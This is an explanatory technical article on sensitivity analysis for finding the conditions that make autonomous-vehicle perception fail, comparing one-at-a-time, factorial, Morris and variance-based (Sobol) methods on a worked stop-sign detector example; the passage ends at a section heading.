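# Sensitivity analysis for finding the input factors that make machine perception fail

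## What is varied, what is measured and what the ranking is for

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each varying input contributes to the variation in a system's output. Engineers have long used it on models of climate, nuclear accidents and river floods. Here the system is machine perception software, usually a trained neural network, which turns data from a camera, lidar or radar into statements such as "stop sign, 30 metres ahead". Fog, a low sun, a parked van or some combination of them can make the software fail, and nobody can test every combination. So testers vary the conditions systematically, record how the output changes and rank the conditions by their effect on failures. They then use the ranking to decide which conditions to focus on in their remaining tests.

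### A stop sign and the chain behind it

Suppose a car drives at 30 miles per hour towards a stop sign, with a camera behind its windscreen. The perception system has to recognise the sign while the car still has room to stop. To work out how much room that is, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, add the distance the car covers during the reaction time to the distance it needs for braking:

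stopping distance (m) = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient of the road. At 48.29 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, the sum is 25.84 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). Rain makes the sign harder to recognise and also nearly doubles the distance at which it must be recognised.

*CV-HAZOP*, a hazard checklist for computer vision by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, divides the chain between the sign and the answer into light sources, the medium that the light crosses, the objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. It treats this chain as a flow of information. The scene initially holds everything the system needs, but each stage can lose or distort some of it, and later stages receive only what earlier ones pass on.

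In the scene itself, the height of the sun, the clouds, graffiti on the sign and a van in front of it all matter. So does distance, largely because it sets how many pixels the sign covers. Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, calculate the width of an object in the image as

w = R · 2·arctan(W / 2D) / FOV

with W the object's width, D its distance, FOV the camera's horizontal field of view and R the width of the image in pixels. Their camera, at General Motors, has 2,048 pixels across 24.9 degrees. A traffic sign 62 cm wide then covers roughly 113 pixels at the dry stopping distance and about 58 at the wet one. Beyond 129 m it shrinks to 23 pixels or fewer.

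The next factors are the atmosphere, where fog and raindrops absorb and scatter light, and then the windscreen, which bends it. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*, tested two perception models against different windscreen configurations. They found a gap in performance and doubt that the optical metrics in current requirements are enough to detect it. A car maker that trains a network on one car model and installs it in another has changed an input factor, perhaps without noticing.

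A camera's aperture sets how much light reaches the image sensor. A smaller aperture gives a darker image, which the camera can brighten by increasing the gain (amplification), but this also amplifies noise. The hardware and the software that controls exposure also affect motion blur. In *JOCA* (2025), designing the two together produced sharper images and better detection of small, distant objects. The signal then goes through an image signal processor. *SoK* (2024), a survey of camera pipelines in autonomous vehicles, describes demosaicing as the processor's best-known job. Demosaicing turns a raw mosaic of single-colour values into an image with three colours at every pixel. Many automotive sensors also merge several shots of the same scene, taken at different settings, to handle bright and dark areas at once.

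The neural network then gets its input and typically returns a box around the sign, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester uses these values to compute an **output measure**, a number that summarises one or more runs, such as the distance at which the system first recognises the sign or the miss rate over many runs. A **failure** is an output measure on the wrong side of a stated limit. Vassilev and colleagues average the confidence of five networks and require at least 0.75 before the car comes within 25.55 m of the sign, their fixed distance limit for a dry road. The limit for failure is a choice, and they say that their threshold suits their scenario but is not a universal safety benchmark.

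### Factors, ranges and interactions

A **factor** is any condition along this chain that can vary and may affect the output, such as fog density, sun height, exposure time or the shape of the windscreen. A single pixel is not a factor. The **factor range** is the interval between the lowest and highest values the tester gives a factor, or a probability distribution over that interval.

A factor's rank can depend heavily on the range over which it is varied. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added noise to synthetic road images to match camera gains of 0, 30, 40 and 48 dB. Detection precision hardly changed up to 40 dB, although a few comparisons already showed a significant drop at that level, and it fell clearly at 48 dB. A study that stopped at 40 dB would have ranked gain near the bottom. They trained a separate network for each noise level, so a network trained only on clean images may well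 lose precision at a lower gain.

Random sampling between two bounds also amounts to assuming a uniform distribution, even if the analyst doesn't say so (Venton and Wright, 2024, *Good practice in sensitivity analysis for metrology*, a guide from Britain's National Physical Laboratory). Somebody who draws fog density evenly from 0 to 100%, for example, has assumed that the thickest fog is as common as the thinnest. That is fine for learning how the system behaves in general, but it poorly describes the roads around Phoenix, where thick fog is rare.

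One natural source of ranges is the **operational design domain** (ODD), the conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. A failure in light rain, inside the ODD, is a defect to fix, while a failure in a night blizzard may only confirm that the ODD should exclude blizzards. Vassilev and colleagues also regard tests under extreme conditions as vital for finding where the ODD should end.

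Two factors have an **interaction** when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, exposure time interacts with daylight because a long exposure makes a dark scene visible but washes out a bright one, so exposure time has no single effect unless the light level is specified.

It is easier to isolate a factor's effect when the tester can set the factor than when the tester can only observe it. In a simulator, two runs can differ in fog and nothing else. In recordings, light, season and traffic vary along with the fog, and drivers probably slowed down. If misses are more frequent in the foggy recordings, the cause may be the fog or the grey dawn that came with it. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that when inputs are correlated, fixing one also affects the others, and the classical division of the output's variance no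 longer holds. Sometimes the factor isn't even recorded. Bar-Shalom and colleagues could not study apertures with the well-known driving datasets BDD and KITTI, because such datasets often leave the optics unspecified and typically lack the depth of each pixel, which is needed to simulate the aperture. They rendered about 41,000 synthetic images instead. On a test track, a crew can choose the car's speed and park a van in front of a sign, but it has to wait for real fog.

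### Three uses of a ranking

Testers want a ranking for at least three purposes, and a ranking that serves one can mislead in another.

*Prioritisation* means finding the factors most worth attention. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) gives the standard definition, in which the most important factor is the one whose true value, once known, would reduce the output's variance the most. The usual measure is the share of variance due to one factor alone (the first-order Sobol index, which the section on variance-based indices explains). Nobody knows exactly how often thick fog occurs, for example, so its distribution has to be assumed, and that assumption can change which factor ranks first. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) addresses this with a strict rule that a factor counts as most important only if its smallest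 share under any of the candidate distributions exceeds the largest share of every other factor.

*Fixing* means finding the factors that testers can leave at one value without affecting the results. Testers usually do this by **screening**, a first study that takes few model runs and separates factors that matter from factors that seem not to. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, demonstrate screening on a model of a river that may overflow its dyke. After 45 runs, they could fix three of the eight inputs, including the river's width, at their nominal values.

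*Mapping* means finding the values at which failures occur, such as how thick the fog and how low the sun must be before the system misses the sign.

One measure does not suit every purpose, because a measure used to decide which factors to fix has to include interactions. In the earlier example of exposure and light, suppose that a short exposure works only in bright scenes and a long one only in dark scenes, and that both kinds of scene are equally common. Each exposure then fails half the time. Knowing only the exposure doesn't help predict whether a run will fail, so the share of the variance it explains by itself is zero, and a tester who relied on that number would fix it. If the tester fixed it at "short", the tests would find the failures in dark scenes but miss those in bright scenes, which occur only with a long exposure.

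Mapping identifies the factors that cause failures, which may not be the ones that contribute most to the variance. Suppose clouds vary the recognition distance uniformly between 50 and 90 m, while in one run out of a hundred a parked van cuts it to 13 m. Clouds then account for about four-fifths of the variance, but the van causes every failure, because 50 m is still ample on a dry road. Prioritisation by variance would lead the testers to study clouds instead of the van.

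*Target sensitivity analysis* measures how strongly each factor influences whether a critical outcome occurs. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) distinguishes it from *conditional* analysis, which measures influence only within the critical region. For the stop sign, target analysis shows which factors make the system miss the 25.55 m limit, and conditional analysis shows which factors make a late recognition even later. These factors may differ. A target measure gives only the strength of a factor's influence, so a map of failures also needs the factor values at which failures occur.

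*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) states that no single method suits ranking, screening and mapping. The order of the factors alone is also weak evidence for any of these purposes. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the example of three factors with scaled importances of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02, where the second deserves priority and the third can probably be held constant. If the values were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, the second factor would still rank first, but the ranking would be of almost no use.

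### Average scores, failure searches and attribution maps

Several other kinds of study sound similar to sensitivity analysis. The most common reports an average robustness score, which is a system's mean accuracy on a set of degraded images. A mean of 80% could come from a small loss of accuracy under every condition or a large loss in fog alone. Such scores are useful for comparing systems, but Zendel and colleagues argue that benchmark datasets, which serve to rank algorithms, are not suited to showing that one algorithm works reliably under difficult conditions. People also use the term "sensitivity analysis" interchangeably with "uncertainty analysis", which measures how uncertain an output is but doesn't identify which input is responsible. According to Venton and Wright, the review *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) found that 24 of 280 highly cited papers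 labelled as sensitivity analysis contained only uncertainty analysis.

A failure search instead uses an optimiser to find a combination of fog, light and occlusion that makes the system miss the sign. Finding one is useful proof that the system can fail, but it doesn't show whether the fog was necessary or how common such combinations are. The search also samples most heavily where failures are likely, so simple counts from its log give biased estimates of each factor's effect.

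Attribution maps are the most likely source of confusion, because some of the neural-network literature also calls them sensitivity analysis. An attribution map colours the pixels of one image by their influence on the network's answer. For a stop sign, it might highlight the white letters. The map can help explain one decision, and it can reveal that a network relies on the pole instead of the sign. It does not give the miss rate at twice the fog density, and the pixels it highlights are not conditions, such as weather, that a tester can specify in a test plan.

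### Where the methods came from, and why perception strains them

The word "factor" comes from the design of experiments, in which engineers set several conditions to chosen levels and work out the effect of each from the results. Analysts of computer models began by taking the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input at one nominal point, which Iooss and Lemaître call the first historical approach. It works well if the model is close to linear. From the late 1980s, statisticians developed global methods, which cover the whole range of every input.

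Machine perception has the problems of both traditions. Zendel and colleagues listed 52 parameters along the imaging chain and combined them with guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than" to produce 947 hazard entries. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take 2⁵², or about 4.5 quadrillion, runs.

A deterministic computer model returns the same result every time, as Venton and Wright note, but a real test repeated under the same settings usually does not. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe perception outputs as random and say that current metrics ignore this. If the output is only a yes or no, each run gives very little information. If the true miss rate is 10%, an estimate from fifty runs has a standard error of about four percentage points, which can easily hide the difference between two factors. If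 the miss rate is one in a thousand, fifty runs will most likely show no failures.

Abrupt changes in a network's output are another problem for derivatives. In some of their rainy runs, Vassilev and colleagues saw the networks' confidence rise in sudden steps as the car approached the sign. A derivative is zero on the flat part of a step and enormous at its edge, and neither value is a good measure of the factor's effect over its range. Global methods cope better but need many model calls. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating one input's Sobol index to within 10% commonly takes around 10,000. That many calls are easy to run for a river formula, but a perception study has to render or record a whole approach to the sign for each one, and on a test track somebody has to drive it.

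## One-at-a-time, factorial and Morris designs

A tester who can do only a few dozen runs has to choose them carefully. Statisticians call the list of runs, with the value of each factor in each run, a *design*. When the output measure is a miss rate, the tester uses each run to show the system a batch of images under one condition, such as fog at night with a clean lens, and count the signs it misses. The total number of images needed is the number of runs times the number of images in each.

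Designs are easiest to compare on a system whose behaviour is completely known, so take an invented detector. Its three factors are fog (F), darkness (D) and dirt on the lens (L), each either absent (0) or present (1), and its miss rate is

miss rate = 0.02 + 0.04F + 0.04D + 0.10L + 0.60FD

The last term is an interaction, because it adds 0.60 only when fog and darkness occur together. The formula gives eight miss rates:

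| | Clean lens | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Foggy day | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Clear night | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Foggy night | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The tester doesn't know the formula and learns only the miss rates for the conditions in the design. For now, we assume that every measured miss rate is exact.

### One factor at a time

**One-factor-at-a-time** (OFAT) testing starts with a baseline condition, where the tester measures the miss rate once. The tester then changes one factor, measures again, sets the factor back and moves on to the next. With two values per factor and k factors, this takes k + 1 runs. The effect of factor i is

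effect of i = y(baseline with factor i changed) − y(baseline)

where y is the output measure, here the miss rate.

The invented detector's miss rate rises by 0.04 with fog, 0.04 with darkness and 0.10 with dirt when each is changed alone from a clear day with a clean lens, so dirt ranks first. A tester who then fixes fog and darkness at 0 and uses the remaining tests on dirty lenses will never see a miss rate above 0.12, although the miss rate on a foggy night is 0.7.

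This happens because of the choice of baseline. If the baseline were a foggy night, removing the fog would cut the miss rate from 0.70 to 0.06, an effect of 0.64, and dirt would still have an effect of 0.10. But testers tend to choose a baseline at which the system works, where changing one factor at a time doesn't reveal an interaction between two bad conditions. Corruption benchmarks have the same weakness because they typically degrade clean images in one way at a time.

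### Every combination, or a fraction of them

A **full factorial** design runs every combination of the chosen values, which takes (number of levels)^k runs. A factor's *main effect* is the mean output over all runs in which the factor is present minus the mean over all runs in which it is absent. For fog that is

(0.06 + 0.70 + 0.16 + 0.80)/4 − (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.16)/4 = 0.43 − 0.09 = 0.34

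Darkness also has an average effect of 0.34, and dirt has one of 0.10. The ranking is reversed because, in the same eight runs, fog adds 0.04 by day and 0.64 by night. Half the difference, 0.30, is the standard measure of the interaction between fog and darkness. Dirt adds 0.10 in every condition, so it doesn't interact with either factor.

The number of runs in a full factorial design grows quickly with the number of factors and levels. Five factors take 32 runs at two levels and 243 at three, and the tester needs the third level to detect curvature in a factor's effect. Much of the information from these runs is of doubtful value. With five two-level factors, there are 5 main effects, 10 interactions between pairs and 16 interactions among three or more factors. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) cites substantial evidence from physical experiments that main effects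 and pairwise interactions are more likely to matter than higher-order interactions.

A **fractional factorial** design exploits this by running only a carefully chosen part of the full set. For the invented detector, a half fraction might consist of the four runs with an odd number of bad conditions: fog alone, darkness alone, dirt alone, and all three together. The miss rates are 0.06, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.80. Fog and darkness again come out at 0.34, which is right. Dirt comes out at

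(0.12 + 0.80)/2 − (0.06 + 0.06)/2 = 0.40

which is four times its true effect and puts it first again. In these four runs the lens is dirty exactly when fog and darkness are both absent or both present, so the design cannot separate the effect of dirt from the interaction of fog and darkness. The estimate is the sum of the two, 0.10 + 0.30. Statisticians say that the design *confounds*, or *aliases*, them. The other half fraction, with an even number of bad conditions, gives 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20, as if a dirty lens helped the detector see.

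So a fraction with as many runs as OFAT fails in a different way. OFAT from a clear day overlooks the interaction entirely, whereas the half fraction picks it up but credits part of it to the wrong factor. Statisticians grade fractions by *resolution*, which indicates how badly they confound:

- At resolution III, at least one main effect is confounded with a pairwise interaction, as dirt is here.
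- At resolution IV, main effects are clear of pairwise interactions, but at least two of those interactions are confounded with each other.
- At resolution V, main effects and pairwise interactions are all clear of one another.

Woods and Lewis work through a resolution IV design with four factors in eight runs. If the tester added rain as the detector's fourth factor, this design would estimate the effect of dirt correctly. The tester would also find an interaction of 0.30, but could not tell whether it came from fog with darkness or from dirt with rain. A resolution V design for five factors needs 16 runs, half the full set. Woods and Lewis think resolution V usually takes too many runs for screening, and report that resolution III is the most common choice.

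Some fractional designs spread each interaction across many main-effect estimates. The 12-run Plackett–Burman design handles up to 11 factors, and each main-effect estimate includes plus or minus a third of every pairwise interaction that doesn't involve that factor. Suppose the invented detector had eight more factors, all harmless. Fog and darkness would still score 0.34. Dirt would score either 0.20 or 0, and each of the eight harmless factors would appear to raise or lower the miss rate by 0.10. A tester who knows this can look for one interaction that explains all nine distortions, but this is much harder with several interactions or noisy measurements.

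A tester can also improve OFAT itself by running the usual k + 1 conditions and then their mirror images, in which every absent factor is present and every present factor is absent. This takes only 2k + 2 runs, or 12 for five factors, and measures each factor's effect twice, once with all other factors absent and once with all of them present. For fog, the two results are 0.04 and 0.64. Their average equals the main effect of 0.34, and the gap between them shows that fog interacts with at least one other factor, but not which. With three factors, this design is the full factorial. With more, a factor's interactions with different partners can cancel out, so the design can miss them.

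### Morris: many baselines instead of one

To avoid relying on a single baseline, the tester can repeat OFAT from many baselines chosen at random. Max Morris proposed this in 1991 in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. His method doesn't assume that only a few factors matter, that the output only rises or only falls as a factor increases, or that a simple polynomial describes the system.

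The tester first scales each factor's range to run from 0 to 1 and divides it into p equally spaced levels. A computer then picks a random starting point on this grid. From there the tester changes one factor by a fixed step Δ, then a second factor without setting the first one back, and so on in random order until every factor has moved once. This path, or *trajectory*, takes k + 1 runs and gives one **elementary effect** for each factor:

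d_i(x) = [y(x₁, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_k) − y(x)] / Δ

Suppose a trajectory for the invented detector starts on a clear night with a clean lens, where the miss rate is 0.06. Dirtying the lens raises the miss rate to 0.16, an elementary effect of 0.10. Adding fog raises it to 0.80, an effect of 0.64. Changing night to day lowers it to 0.16, and because this step changes darkness by −1, the elementary effect of darkness is also 0.64.

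After r trajectories, at a total cost of r(k + 1) runs, the tester has r elementary effects for each factor and summarises them with two numbers:

μ*_i = (1/r) · Σ |d_i|

σ_i = √[ Σ (d_i − μ_i)² / (r − 1) ]

Here μ_i is the mean of the signed elementary effects, μ* measures the average size of a factor's effect, and σ measures how much that effect varies across the input space.

Fog's elementary effect is 0.04 by day and 0.64 by night, and a random trajectory is equally likely to sample either. With many trajectories, fog's μ* therefore approaches 0.34 and its σ approaches 0.30. Darkness has the same values, while dirt has a μ* of 0.10 and a σ of 0. Like the full factorial, the Morris method ranks fog and darkness above dirt, and the nonzero σ for fog and darkness shows that their effects vary with conditions.

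Morris used the plain mean μ. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, replaced it with μ* because effects with opposite signs can cancel. In the earlier exposure-time example, a long exposure has an elementary effect on the miss rate of −1 in dark scenes and +1 in bright ones. μ is therefore 0, although exposure determines every outcome, while μ* and σ are both 1. Comparing μ with μ* requires no extra runs and shows whether a factor always moves the output in the same direction.

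A large σ can mean that the factor interacts with another or that its own effect is nonlinear, and Morris's statistics cannot distinguish the two. If light fog had no effect and thick fog blocked the camera's view, σ would be large even without any interaction. In the invented detector, a large σ must come from an interaction, because each factor has only two levels and a nonlinear effect needs at least three to show.

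The choice of output measure also affects σ. In the flood example of Iooss and Lemaître, σ was much smaller than μ* for every influential input when the output was the height of the overflow, which suggests additive effects. They then changed the output to the cost of the dyke, which includes a charge for maintenance or flooding that rises towards a million euros as the water nears the top and stays there once the river floods. For four inputs, σ now had the same order of magnitude as μ*, although the river was the same. A similar change is likely in perception tests when the output changes from the distance at which the system recognises a sign to a yes or no on whether that distance met the limit. A low sun and a dirty lens might each take 15 m off the distance, an additive effect, but cause a failure only when they occur together.

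Woods and Lewis report that Morris used three or four trajectories, while Campolongo and colleagues put the typical number between 10 and 50. For the invented detector, four trajectories have a one in 16 chance of testing fog only by day. Fog would then score 0.04, with a σ of 0, and rank below dirt, as it does in OFAT. With 20 trajectories, the chance is about one in a million. The estimate of μ* would still typically vary by about 0.07 either way, so 20 trajectories are enough to separate 0.34 from 0.10 but not from 0.30. Campolongo and colleagues ran into this limit when they used 10 trajectories to rank three groups of inputs whose true importance was nearly equal. The scores were similar, but the order was not exact.

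The costs for five factors compare as follows:

| Design | Runs for k factors | Runs for k = 5 | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAT | k + 1 | 6 | All interactions |
| OFAT plus mirror image | 2k + 2 | 12 | Which factors interact |
| Half fraction, two levels | 2^(k−1) | 16 | Higher interactions, curvature |
| Full factorial, two levels | 2^k | 32 | Curvature |
| Morris, r = 20 | r(k + 1) | 120 | Interaction or curvature |
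| Full factorial, three levels | 3^k | 243 | Behaviour between the levels |

For five yes-or-no factors, the full factorial is a better choice than Morris, since it needs about a quarter of the runs and identifies each interaction. At two levels and r = 20, Morris needs fewer runs only when there are at least eight factors (180 runs against 256). With 20 factors, Morris takes 420 runs and the full factorial over a million. Morris also suits factors with many levels, such as fog density or sun height.

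For the 52 parameters that Zendel and colleagues listed, 10 trajectories would take 530 runs. Campolongo and colleagues show how to reduce this number by moving whole groups of factors at once, which works with μ* because μ* ignores the signs of the effects. If a tester grouped the parameters by the six parts of the imaging chain, 10 trajectories would take 70 runs, but the tester would not learn which parameters matter within each part.

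Random trajectories can also leave large gaps in the factor space or repeat the same point. Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 trajectories before running the system and keep the 10 or so that lie furthest apart. Yu and Joseph (2026), in *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*, argue that this pushes the points towards the edges and leaves the interior unexplored. Their designs change one factor at a time but spread the runs to leave as few gaps as possible. Filling the gaps matters most when the tester also wants to fit a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the system, to the same runs. Yu and Joseph also offer a version that uses some of the runs for points outside the one-at-a-time pattern, which explores the space more flexibly but screens somewhat less accurately.

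### The geometric argument against OFAT

Saltelli and Annoni presented the best-known case against OFAT in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), and hoped that it would be "possibly definitive". It needs no assumptions about the system. Scale every factor's range to a length of 1, so that all combinations of two factors form a square, those of three a cube and those of more a hypercube, and put the baseline in the centre. An OFAT run changes one factor by at most ½, so it can reach the middle of a face but never a corner. Every run therefore lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills a share of the cube equal to

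π^(k/2) / [2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The share is 0.79 for two factors (a circle in a square), 0.52 for three and 0.0025 for ten. With ten factors, OFAT cannot reach 99.75% of the space. Even the remaining quarter of a percent flatters it, because the runs lie only on a cross inside the sphere. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) calls the figure "a very generous upper bound".

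The invented detector has its baseline in a corner instead of the centre, but the result is similar. OFAT tests 4 of the 8 combinations of its three two-level factors, and with ten such factors it would test 11 of 1,024.

The argument shows which regions OFAT leaves untested, but not whether there is anything to find in them. Any finite set of runs, including 120 Morris runs, fills no volume, so a the test of a design is whether its runs allow the tester to predict the rest of the space. If the effects add, OFAT predicts every corner correctly. The invented detector's effects do not add, so OFAT predicts a miss rate of 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.20 on a foggy night with a dirty lens, when the true rate is 0.80. Volume is also a poor measure of how much a region matters on the road, because foggy nights are less common than clear days. Saltelli (2016) compares a ten-factor OFAT study to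 "total blindness" about the model's behaviour, which is right for models with many interactions but too harsh for those without any.

### When one at a time is enough

OFAT remains popular, partly for good reasons. Yu and Joseph, who want to improve on it, still call it the simplest and most intuitive way to screen factors without fitting a model or adding assumptions. If a tester changes only the fog and the miss rate rises, the fog is responsible, and an engineer can start working on the problem right away. With a fractional design, the engineer first has to work out which factor or interaction caused a surprising result. On a test track, where someone has to dirty the lens or wait for dark, six conditions are also far easier to arrange than 32.

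*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* gives further reasons why modellers keep to OFAT. They trust their baseline and prefer to stay near it, and moving many factors at once makes a model more likely to crash. The second reason is an argument for the other designs, since a crash exposes a bug. The paper also relays another explanation, that a full exploration may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. A manufacturer that tested the invented detector with OFAT could report a worst miss rate of 0.12, but with a full factorial it would have to report 0.80.

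The same paper describes OFAT as perfunctory unless the model is proven to be linear. Linearity is a stricter condition than necessary for a ranking. The effects only have to add, so a factor's effect can be nonlinear as long as the other factors don't change it. Without the 0.60FD term in the invented detector, OFAT gives effects of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10 from any baseline, the same as the full factorial, with half as many runs.

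Nobody can prove in advance that the effects add for a neural network, but a tester can check with one more run in which every factor is present. The OFAT results predict 0.20 for that run. If the tester measures 0.80, the effects don't add and the ranking is unreliable. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel in a single run.

Long before the geometric argument, Daniel (1973) considered one-at-a-time experiments economical when random error is small compared with the expected main effects. He warned that the estimates may be biased, usually because of interactions between pairs of factors, and the invented detector shows this bias. Keeping random error small enough is also hard when the output is a miss rate.

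### How many images a miss rate needs

So far every miss rate has been exact. In practice, the tester estimates it from n images, and the estimate varies from one batch to the next. If the true miss rate is p and the images are independent, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is therefore

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

To tell fog's 0.06 from the baseline's 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, the tester needs

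n = (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² = 760

images in each condition. The difference of 0.04 is then four standard errors, which leaves little doubt. All four OFAT conditions together take 3,040 images. Accepting a standard error of 0.02 cuts this to 190 per condition, but then a harmless factor could look almost as bad as fog by chance.

Twenty video frames from one approach to a sign are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene, and if the system misses the sign in one frame it will probably miss it in the next. If the 760 images came from 38 approaches of 20 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within an approach, they would carry about as much information as 72 independent images.

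In a simulator, the tester can use fewer scenes by rendering the same ones with and without fog. If every sign missed in clear air is also missed in fog, only the 4% of scenes whose outcome changes contribute to the difference. About 384 scenes then give the same standard error of 0.01.

Factorial designs also have an advantage here because every image contributes to every main effect. Suppose the tester has 760 images in total. Dividing them among the four OFAT conditions gives an estimated fog effect of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Dividing them among all eight combinations gives an estimate of 0.34 with a standard error of about 0.024. Most of the gain comes from the larger effect, since the factorial design includes the foggy nights on which the detector fails. A tester who allots 760 images to every run of a larger design, because one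 OFAT comparison needed that many, wastes most of them.

The Morris method is more vulnerable to noise. Morris designed it for deterministic models, and *An Efficient Morris Method-Based Framework for Simulation Factor Screening* also concentrates on them. That framework adds control over the false discovery rate (the share of harmless factors among those that pass the screening). When miss rates are noisy, μ* is biased upward, because taking absolute values turns random errors in both directions into positive numbers. If each run uses 50 fresh images and the miss rate is around 0.10, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.06. A factor with no effect then gets a μ* of about 0.05, which is more than fog really adds on a clear day, and adding trajectories does not reduce it. The plain mean μ shrinks towards zero as trajectories accumulate, so a factor with a modest μ*, a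 μ near zero and a σ no larger than the noise is probably harmless. Using more images per run also helps, as does reusing the same scenes before and after each step.

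## Variance-based indices and measures aimed at failures

The Morris method shows that fog and darkness affect the invented detector more than dirt does, and that their effects vary. Unlike the Morris method, Sobol indices show how much of the variation in the detector's output comes from fog alone and how much from fog and darkness acting together. The mathematician Ilya Sobol popularised these indices in the early 1990s.

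### Splitting the variance

Treat each factor as a random variable with a stated distribution, and assume for now that the factors are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. The output Y is then random as well, with mean f₀. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, write it as a sum of terms for single factors, pairs, triples and so on:

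Y = f₀ + Σ f_i(X_i) + Σ f_ij(X_i, X_j) + …

f_i(X_i) = E[Y | X_i] − f₀

f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[Y | X_i, X_j] − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f₀

Here E[Y | X_i] is the mean output when factor i has a known value and all other factors vary. Every term after f₀ averages to zero. Because the factors are independent, the product of any two different terms averages to zero too, so the cross terms vanish when we square Y − f₀ and take the mean. What remains is a sum of variances:

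Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…k

If each of the detector's three factors is present half the time, its mean miss rate is 0.26 and its formula becomes

miss rate = 0.26 + 0.34(F − ½) + 0.34(D − ½) + 0.10(L − ½) + 0.60(F − ½)(D − ½)

The coefficients 0.34, 0.34 and 0.10 are the main effects from the full factorial design. Each bracket equals +½ or −½, so its square is always ¼, which gives these variances:

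| Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fog alone | 0.34²/4 = 0.0289 | 0.35 |
| Darkness alone | 0.34²/4 = 0.0289 | 0.35 |
| Dirt alone | 0.10²/4 = 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| Fog with darkness | 0.60²/16 = 0.0225 | 0.27 |
| Sum | 0.0828 | 1.00 |

The **first-order index** is the share due to one factor alone, and the **total-order index** adds all the interactions in which the factor takes part:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

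T_i = E[Var(Y | X_~i)] / Var(Y)

where X_~i stands for all factors except i. S_i is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the tester learned the true value of factor i. T_i is the fraction that would remain if the tester knew everything else. Fog has a first-order index of 0.35 and a total of 0.35 + 0.27 = 0.62. The three totals add up to 1.27, because the interaction counts towards both fog and darkness.

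The gap between a factor's total index T_i and its first-order index S_i measures only its interactions with other factors. A factor with a curved effect but no interactions has S_i = T_i, though its Morris σ would be large. A full decomposition for k factors has 2^k − 1 terms, or 31 for five factors, so analysts with many factors usually compute only the first-order and total indices.

### The same detector in different weather

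Now suppose that fog is present 1% of the time, darkness 30% and dirt 50%, still independently. The detector and its eight miss rates are unchanged, but the shares are not:

| Share of variance | Equal odds | Fog 1%, darkness 30%, dirt 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fog alone | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Darkness alone | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Dirt alone | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Fog with darkness | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Fog, total | 0.62 | 0.29 |

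A yes-or-no factor present with probability p contributes its squared average effect times p(1 − p) to the variance. For fog, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.0099. Fog's average effect also falls, from 0.34 to 0.22, because fewer of the foggy hours are dark. Dirt still contributes 0.0025, but the total variance falls from 0.0828 to 0.0042.

Both rankings are correct, because a ranking depends on the stated distribution as well as the system. A report that ranks fog first without giving the distribution is therefore incomplete. Small errors in the distribution can also change the ranking. If fog were present 2.1% of the time instead of 1%, its total index would overtake dirt's, and few testers know the frequency of fog on their roads that precisely.

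Checking this requires no new runs, because the tester can reuse the old outputs and weight each one by how much more or less common its condition is under the new distribution. Reweighting works better from equal odds to rare fog than the other way around. In a sample drawn at equal odds, a quarter of the runs are foggy nights, and each gets a weight of 0.012 to represent the rarer fog. In a sample drawn with rare fog, only 0.3% of runs are foggy nights, so each would need a weight of 83 to represent equal odds.

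Hart and Gremaud automate the check with a method that finds the small change in the input distributions that would alter an index the most, then recomputes the indices by reweighting. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018) tests a version of this method on a simple model of atmospheric convection with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs were the most influential, but their order was uncertain. Another had little influence even after the perturbation. When Hart and Gremaud gave this last input a skewed distribution, all the indices at first appeared robust, but only because the algorithm had made very small perturbations. They had to divide the input space differently to get a meaningful test.

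### Estimating the indices from runs

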